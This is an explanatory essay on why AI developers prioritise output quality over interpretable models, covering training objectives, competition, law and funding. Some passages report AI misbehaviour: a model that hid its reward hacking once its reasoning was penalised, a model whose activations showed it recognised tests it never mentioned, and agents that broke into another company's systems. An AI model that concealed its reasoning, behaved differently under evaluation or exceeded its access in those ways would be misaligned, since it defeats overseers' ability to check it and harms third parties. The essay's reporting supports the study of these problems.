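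At each stage, the researchers estimated how many neurons at the subject noun were needed to control at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. This number usually fell after the models had learned the rule, and levelled off about halfway through training. But the fall was uneven. In the larger model, the number was about 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose sharply when training became unstable.

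For the larger model at the end of training, the researchers built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, partly by hand. They ran the model on a singular sentence but gave the circuit its activations from the plural version, and vice versa. This moved the model's preference 83 percent of the way to the other verb. Doing the same with about 6,000 times as many neurons moved it 88 percent of the way. The small circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, though the model has at least one weaker route for the same information.

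So nobody had to sacrifice anything to get a compact circuit here. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons in ordinary models can be as sparse a basis as SAE features, and Cammarata's observation that larger networks have narrower neurons. But the study covers one rule of English grammar, and the models did not get better at it as the circuits shrank. The larger model's accuracy fell from 99.0 percent at step 2,000 to 94.8 percent at the end. Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuits shrink.

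Gao and colleagues saw the opposite in their weight-sparse models, where training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The two results come from different kinds of model and different tasks, so both can be right. Together they give no reason to expect longer training to reliably make models easier or harder to read.

### Where readable models already match opaque ones

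For many predictions from structured data, a readable model may be as accurate as an opaque one. Structured data come in columns with known meanings, such as a person's age or number of earlier offences. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that carefully built simple models often predict as well as opaque ones on such data, and she applied the argument to high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some US courts use.

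She expects this because a data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. A developer who claims that a decision needs an opaque model should therefore have looked for a simple one first.

The argument is harder to apply to a model that writes essays or code. A column for age in a table means the same thing in every row, but the meaning of "bank" depends on the text around it. A readable rule that used the word would first need a way to tell its meanings apart, which is part of what a language model has to learn. A few rules can also be enough to predict rearrest because the task uses few facts, but a chatbot that answers questions about history has to store many.

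There may still be many networks that write equally well, some more readable than others, but the readable ones are hard to find. A program can search through short lists of rules and compare their accuracy, but no comparable search exists for networks with billions of parameters. Elhage and colleagues mention readable rule-based systems for healthcare, but they aimed only for a network that takes less work to reverse-engineer and did not expect anyone to understand it at a glance.

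Rudin's argument applies when someone uses a generative model for a structured task. A bank that uses a chatbot to approve or refuse loans based on a form with a dozen fields could probably use a readable scoring rule instead.

### Lower quality, more compute or more design work

A readable model can produce worse outputs, need more compute to produce equally good ones, or take more work to design. The first two are often the same drawback measured in different ways. SoLU without LayerNorm performed like a model 30 to 50 percent smaller, so a developer could have made up for the loss with a model roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to make up for theirs. The extra compute a readable model needs can therefore be modest or impossible to provide.

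Part of the compute penalty comes from current hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Skipping the zeros makes up for some of the difference when fewer than 1 percent of the weights remain. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they argue that even specially built chips could not close the gap, because scattered connections need extra wiring, which takes up chip space.

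Part of the inefficiency also comes from the training method. The program starts with a dense network and calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets back to zero. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training. Gao and colleagues consider these problems solvable, though their early attempts to store less information about the zeroed weights made training worse.

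Once a developer publishes a good method, others can use it without repeating the design work. SoLU needed an added LayerNorm before it was competitive, and weight-sparse training needed a special learning-rate schedule and a gradual reduction in the number of weights. Extra compute, by contrast, is needed for every model a developer trains and every answer it gives.

Interpreting the finished model also takes work, though less if the network is more readable. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's time after a program had isolated it. To find a circuit, they typically ran the program 256 times, with different settings, for each combination of model and task.

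It may be possible to keep a dense model's outputs and use a sparse model only to explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using learned "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect.

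Users of such a pair would get answers of the usual quality, but the explanation would describe a substitute, as it does with a transcoder. A sparse copy of everything a frontier model does would also take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest copying only a narrow, important part of its behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

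## Why developers put output quality first

Developers rarely build readable models, partly because of their cost. Training methods, sales, competition and secrecy also favour good outputs over readable networks. Outsiders can confirm some of these incentives from company documents and the mathematics of training, but can only infer others from how companies behave.

### Training scores only the output

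Schneider divides the training of a language model into up to three phases. The first rewards correct predictions of text, the second rewards responses that match worked examples, and the third rewards responses that people prefer. A common objective for the third phase is to maximise

J = average of r(x, y) − β × D(new model ‖ earlier model)

Here r(x, y) is a reward model's score for response y to prompt x. D is the KL divergence between the current output probabilities and those at the start of the phase, and β sets its weight. Like the loss in the first phase, both terms depend only on the model's outputs, so neither favours a network that is easier to trace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI models are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans".

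It is well documented that training objectives lack a term for readability, but the reason is less clear. A developer could subtract λ × U from the objective, where U measures how unreadable the network is, but nobody has a good definition of U. Elhage and colleagues used concentrated activations as a stand-in, but the unreadable features in their SoLU models may have ended up where evaluators weren't looking. When Google accidentally penalised talk of hacking in a model's written reasoning, the model hacked more and mentioned it less. Developers may leave the term out because they don't know how to measure readability, and not only because they don't care about it.

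### Benchmarks for outputs, no agreed measure of understanding

A test of 1,000 questions with an answer key takes a few hours to run and gives a score with a margin of error of about 3 points. A team can change its training method, run the test overnight and learn whether a large improvement was real. A team that wanted to show it understood its model better would first have to choose a measure, and the result depends heavily on which one it chooses. By one measure researchers can interpret 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and by another about 70 percent. Labels for sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries can score as well on a randomised network as on a trained one.

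METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But nobody could give even a rough figure for how fast Anthropic's understanding of those models is improving.

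Easy measurement plausibly draws effort towards outputs, because a manager can set a target for a benchmark score, but this is an inference. It may also draw effort towards the wrong outputs, because benchmark tasks are well specified, unlike much real programming. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that its writer, who uses coding agents every day, went back to Claude Opus 4.5 because the successor model had stopped following instructions within weeks. One customer's complaint proves little about a model.

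### What customers pay for

In 2025, most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that used its models in their own products, Amodei told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. By the third quarter of 2026, it was taking in $16.8 billion a quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to go public.

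That was 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, but thezvi considers it slow growth for Anthropic. The possible reasons thezvi gives include customers' dislike of some versions of Claude Opus and a strong rival model from OpenAI. The revenue figures are documented, but the reasons are thezvi's interpretation. If that interpretation is right, a developer loses sales within months of releasing a disappointing model. There is no similar evidence that customers leave because a model is hard to interpret.

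Even customers who want explanations may be unable to tell which ones are worth paying for. A programmer can run generated code to see whether it works, but as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful. A company that spent heavily on faithful explanations would have to compete with one whose model wrote convincing explanations for the price of a few hundred tokens. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market, where the owner of a good car cannot get a good price for it if buyers cannot recognise that it is good. We can only guess whether this has held back better explanations of AI, since companies have hardly tried to sell them.

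### Releases every few weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Researchers doing careful studies can hardly keep up with such a schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of METR's eleven-week visit and Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its report.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the position of AI companies to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model and can release it now or study it for three months first. Each cell in this table shows invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

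| | B studies first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A studies first | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains one point by releasing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each by waiting. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, signed a petition in 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier" and argued that companies must coordinate to slow down.

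In a filing quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which supports part of this account. But if a reputation for care added more than one point to a company's payoff by attracting staff and customers, studying first would become the better choice whatever the rival did. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this happens, and calls it a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

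Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the effect exists but objects that when a company leads in order to set an example, it also pushes its rivals to build stronger models faster.

### The bitter lesson

Developers also have a historical reason to expect more from larger models than from more carefully designed ones. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton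 thought adding such knowledge usually helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but held back progress in the long run.

The systems that lost were often readable, because people had written their rules. But Sutton's examples concern what people build into a system before it learns, so they don't show that readability itself holds a system back. The examples therefore don't count against a weight-sparse model, which learns all its rules from data, just as an ordinary model does.

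The results of scaling are also easier to predict than those of interpretability research. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei's view that AI's abilities have risen smoothly despite talk of breakthroughs and walls. A company can therefore estimate roughly what a larger training run will achieve, but not whether a year of interpretability research will produce anything. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, suggested that researchers would turn to predictability and interpretability as the last obstacles if larger models kept improving but remained unreliable at simple tasks. Fast progress in 2026 has given developers little reason to change their priorities.

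### Explanations that help competitors

Explaining a model's outputs can make the model easier to copy. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding up n inputs, each multiplied by a secret weight, plus a constant. A rival who sees only the scores needs n + 1 well-chosen applications to work out the formula. If the bank also reports how much each score would change per unit of each input, one application is enough, because those numbers are the weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that such explanations also make small two-layer neural networks much easier to copy.

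Nobody could copy a frontier model this way, but its written reasoning is still valuable to rivals as training data. If a model writes 2,100 tokens of reasoning to reach a single number, a rival who sees the reasoning can train another model to imitate every step, rather than having only the number to learn from. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the original chain of thought from users.

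Secrecy also limits the people who are supposed to examine the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi reports that the evaluators get less, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. The restrictions also have a safety purpose, since someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy is for safety and how much is for business.

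### The case for testing instead of reading

Developers can defend these priorities. People often rely on things they don't understand, as long as the results are good. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors were right to prescribe it before the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works in 1971. A useful system that nobody can interpret can be worth more than a weaker one that people understand, and developers can find many faults by testing a system's behaviour without looking inside it.

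Statistics can even limit the risk that remains. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so a developer who sees no failures in 100,000 tests can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1 request in 33,000. For drafting emails, that is excellent. But a system that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day, which is a serious matter if one failure means breaking into someone else's computers.

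The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Otherwise, a perfect score limits only the failure rate under test. Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, a model might behave differently while being tested. In a June 2026 paper, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, argued that human understanding of AI is falling behind its capabilities. Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping out of human reach* reports that they also warn that future systems could learn to give the answers evaluators expect without revealing how they really reason.

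Anthropic's NLA study gives this warning some support. On many evaluations, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations referred to tests even though the model never mentioned them. Amodei similarly thinks that testing a model for deceit by watching what it says is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but it would be foolish to rely on them.

Horvitz and West still support behavioural testing, but they want developers to supplement benchmarks with tests that are closer to real conditions. This could make tests harder for models to recognise, but cannot guarantee it. Their broader claim is hard to measure. Horvitz (2024) wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* that capabilities were emerging faster than understanding, but without an agreed measure of understanding, nobody can say how much the gap has grown since then.

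Horvitz and West also worry about the people who use AI. They expect users to question AI decisions less, and perhaps to lose interest in understanding them, as the systems become part of everyday life. That would weaken an already weak commercial incentive to explain those decisions, because companies have little reason to provide explanations that nobody asks for.

### Debugging, science, medicine and lawsuits

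Developers' most immediate incentive to pursue interpretability is the need to fix their own products. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions of the model's activations helped Anthropic find the faulty training data. In an earlier exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But debugging requires only enough understanding to find the fault, so it does not give developers a reason to make the whole network readable.

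Scientists often want the explanation more than the output. A model that predicts DNA or protein sequences well may have learned a pattern biologists don't know about, but Amodei notes that such patterns are often hard to understand and bring no biological insight by themselves. A researcher trying to understand a disease may therefore build a model in order to interpret it.

Medical practice also encourages developers to put output quality first, but less strongly. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, mainly on evidence that they are safe and effective. US law does give developers one incentive to explain their software's recommendations. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, though software that analyses medical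 images doesn't qualify. A doctor can review that basis from the patient data and medical guidelines the program used, without knowing what the model's individual neurons did.

Liability could encourage developers to look inside their models or discourage them from doing so. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. In the November essay, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. If courts came to regard looking inside the model as part of reasonable care, developers would have a strong reason to do it. However, a company that finds a problem this way also creates a record that a claimant could use in court, so its lawyers might prefer it not to look. Both effects are inferences.

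A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes opacity more expensive. A court must presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption more easily if it can show what its system did.

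### What the law requires companies to explain

Amodei says AI cannot legally be used in some fields, such as mortgage decisions, because it is opaque. The main rules in Europe and the United States require several kinds of explanation, which often must come from the organisation that uses a model rather than its developer.

| Rule | Who has to explain | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by machine | The logic involved and the likely consequences |
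| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that bases certain harmful decisions on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | Enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The developer of a general-purpose model | Its design, its training and what it is meant to optimise |
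| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender that refuses credit | The specific main reasons |

The EU's Court of Justice clarified the first of these rules in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, so publishing billions of parameters would not meet the requirement. But telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, and this is a counterfactual explanation like those of Goethals and colleagues. The court also ruled that a company cannot withhold an explanation just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy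 against the person's right to an explanation.

The official commentary on the American rule requires a lender's reasons to describe factors it actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason if the lender did consider it. A simple scoring rule meets this requirement easily, but a chatbot's account of its own decision would be risky because it may be plausible without reflecting the factors the chatbot actually used.

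None of these rules requires an account of the computation inside a network. An annex to the AI Act comes closest. It requires developers to describe the model's design and training, including "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but evaluators can have access to the parameters without understanding them. In practice, the law therefore encourages simpler models and explanations based on inputs much more than mechanistic interpretability.

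In 2025 Amodei opposed a legal duty to examine the inside of models, arguing that the methods were too immature for anyone to know what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. This view is convenient for a developer, but Suzuki and Wang's theorem gives it some support, since a law requiring a complete and readable explanation of a capable model might be impossible to satisfy.

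### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused training earlier in the year after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, Axios reports.

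Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve a year earlier. But Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model's training, and its other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

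Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept the promise throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

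Outsiders also cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may simply have reached a natural break between training runs. However, Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore believes the company moved something.

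The financial cost of the delay is no clearer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but there is no sign that they punished it. Anthropic may have sacrificed more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a lead of several months. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the company's revised safety policy among the criticisms of it, because the policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop alone if the risks were too uncertain.

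The delay is thus some evidence that a leading developer will trade a little speed for safety, but weak evidence about readability, because most of the work it made time for concerns security and alignment. Mathur reports a more relevant measure, which is that Anthropic now assesses the effect of significant new algorithms on monitorability before using them in training. If an algorithm improved a model's answers but made its reasoning harder to follow, the company would have to choose between the two.

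## Who pays for interpretability research and what they ask for

AI companies, philanthropies, governments and investors pay for interpretability research, but few publish how much they spend on it alone. Most of the large sums funders announce are for AI safety as a whole, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and training new researchers.

### Staff, computing power and access from AI companies

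Companies that develop frontier models support interpretability mainly by employing researchers and letting them study those models. The cost is hard to establish. Anthropic planned to spend the $3.5 billion it raised in March 2025 on new models, computing capacity, expansion abroad, and research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'*. Anthropic gave no breakdown. Interpretability's share would be $35 million at 1 percent and $350 million at 10 percent.

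Staff numbers help only a little. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving 100 people to safety work, about 2 percent of the 5,300 employees mentioned in WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That figure excludes existing safety teams, and safety work covers much more than interpretability.

Interpretability research inside a company tends to focus on its products. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in Russian, a fault customers would have noticed. But companies also pay for work with no immediate use. OpenAI funded Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models, which need far too much compute to become products.

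Outside researchers usually get money or credits instead of access to internal systems. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). A fellow can use the credits to change a prompt and study the answers, but not to switch off a neuron in an OpenAI model. The fellowship's listed priorities include robustness and the oversight of agents, but not interpretability.

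The developer Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that its AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building black-box monitors for scheming, which don't use the model's activations.

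In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors", including Goodfire, where Cammarata works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs. Depending on the task, assessors can use source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

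This is less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. These limits probably matter less to Goodfire than to a group that examines how OpenAI makes decisions, because Goodfire mostly needs access to the model.

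### How much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to interpretability

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. That figure is separate from the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, which it reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

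Individual grants give a minimum for the interpretability share. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made two grants to Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure develops inside a network during training. One was for $2 million, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), and the other appears as $1,557,000 in the grant list of Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records a third grant, of $743,500, for work led by Christopher Potts. Together they make

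$2,000,000 + $1,557,000 + $743,500 ≈ $4.3 million

or 1.2 percent of the $351 million. The real share is almost certainly higher, because three grants are unlikely to be the whole list.

A more generous estimate is based on the research the funder asked for. Its 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Technical AI Safety RFP (2025)*. Seven of those areas were listed under model transparency. If the money was split evenly among the areas, those seven received a third of it, or about $13 million. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A third of that is about $50 million, or about 14 percent of the $351 million. Both estimates are rough, but even under the higher one, most of the money went to other work.

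Besides considering proposals, Coefficient Giving's staff interview experts, look for neglected topics, pitch them to researchers and help to found organisations. A topic can therefore get money because a grantmaker thinks it important, before any researcher has applied. Two of its program officers list interpretability among their fields, and one used to research it.

Timaeus grew quickly under this system. It began in 2023 as a six-month project with $143,000 from donors on the Manifund platform. In June 2026 it announced that it would merge into Resolution, which has received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution works on alignment theory and experiments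 to support it, so the $160 million doesn't count as interpretability funding, even though Timaeus, an interpretability group, will share in it.

### A call that names the problem

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered funding for interpretability research, but only for work on deception. Each project could receive between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years. The foundation asked for methods that detect when a language model deceives someone or that steer the model away from deception. For detection, it defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best.

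To succeed, a method must also beat those that do not use the model's parameters. Suppose another language model catches 80 out of 100 planted lies by reading only the conversations. A tool that reads activations would have to catch more than 80, with no more false alarms, however much it revealed about the network.

This is a sensible way to check that looking inside a model is worth the effort, but it rewards detection more than explanation. Schmidt Sciences considers supervised probes the best current method for detecting deception. A probe can give an accurate warning without showing how the model came to deceive, so a researcher could meet the target with a long list of weights that nobody can interpret.

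The rules exclude much interpretability research. New training objectives for sparse autoencoders do not qualify unless the researchers test their effect on monitoring or steering. Scientific applications, general auditing methods and predictions of how a model will generalise do not qualify either, unless the work also assesses deception. Gerasimov and colleagues' study of why dictionary entries change from one training run to the next would have needed a different purpose to qualify. Schmidt Sciences does welcome negative results, such as evidence that ordinary further training consistently beats interpretability-based steering methods.

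Successful applicants can ask for computing resources, help from software engineers and credits for frontier models. But indirect costs can't exceed 10 percent of the grant. US universities usually charge far more than that on federal grants, so a university may have to cover part of the project's costs. The programme is a pilot, and clear progress could lead to a much larger programme. Some of the excluded topics fit a broader Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI, which offers up to $5 million per project.

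### Government money with company partners

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when 60 projects received grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is an average of £450,000 per project. More than 800 applicants applied, and 101 reached the second stage. Institute staff helped those 101 improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers made the final assessment.

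Interpretability is one of at least 11 research priorities listed in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, alongside fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. If the fund were split evenly among them, interpretability would get at most about £2.5 million. The three projects the institute chose to describe suggest that the fund is broad. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford want to make the results of training more predictable. Only LawZero's project is close to interpretability, and it concerns a new system rather than existing models.

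Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's assurance that its money does not influence the choice of projects. That is credible for individual applications because the institute uses outside reviewers. It is less clear whether a coalition that includes the developers would choose a topic that all of those developers disliked.

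Researchers can't count on the UK AI Security Institute's fund continuing. In February the institute planned another round for the summer, but it now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to *The Alignment Project*. It still expects to offer other academic grants. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, who have priority access to leading models that most grant recipients lack.

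In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Britain's announcement came a week after the White House called for similar funding. But the American plan set no budget for the programme, so researchers cannot apply for grants until an agency funds it.

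### Goodfire and its investors

Investors need a company that can sell interpretability. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 to build tools for finding and correcting faults in generative models. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million for research and for Ember, a platform that gives customers access to the features inside a model (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). It raised a further $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The three rounds total $207 million over about 18 months. That is about $138 million a year, a little under three times the $50 million that is the higher estimate above for Coefficient Giving's interpretability grants in 2025.

 

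Goodfire has changed its products as it has looked for customers. It now offers a "model design environment" for shaping models during training and extracting scientific knowledge from them. It reports halving a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Goodfire and the company Prima Mente found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. Its other partners include the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. A customer in biology may be paying for the explanation itself, which is rarely true of a chatbot customer.

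Goodfire still does basic research, including the work on neurons by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues. But it also sells tools for reading networks, so it benefits if people believe networks are readable. That is a reason to give extra weight to outside tests of its claims, such as those by inneratom-ai.

Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. OpenAI was then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, and it considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its tools to several developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire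 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. An acquisition by OpenAI might have left other developers without those tools.

### Comparing the bets

Anthropic and Goodfire raised money from investors within weeks of each other in 2025, and both received new valuations in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives Anthropic's valuation that month.

| | Anthropic | Goodfire | Ratio |
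|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, March and April 2025 | $3.5 billion | $50 million | 70 |
| Valuation, February 2026 | $380 billion | $1.25 billion | 304 |
| Later in 2026 | $1.5 trillion on going public | Over $5 billion in takeover talks | Under 300 |

The last row is the least reliable because OpenAI never bought Goodfire. If the price was realistic, both companies became about four times as valuable within the year, so the value investors placed on interpretability grew about as fast as the value they placed on model development but did not catch up.

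These ratios compare two companies, not total spending on two activities, because Anthropic spends some of its money on interpretability and Goodfire spends some of its own on improving models. Calculating a ratio for the whole field would require the developers' internal budgets.

### What a grant can buy

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for outsiders than these sums suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 16 graphics processors for a day and a half to train a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that costs

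16 × 36 × $3 ≈ $1,700

At the speed Goodfire reached, collecting three billion tokens of activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $1,400. The smallest Schmidt Sciences grant could pay for many such runs, even if some failed.

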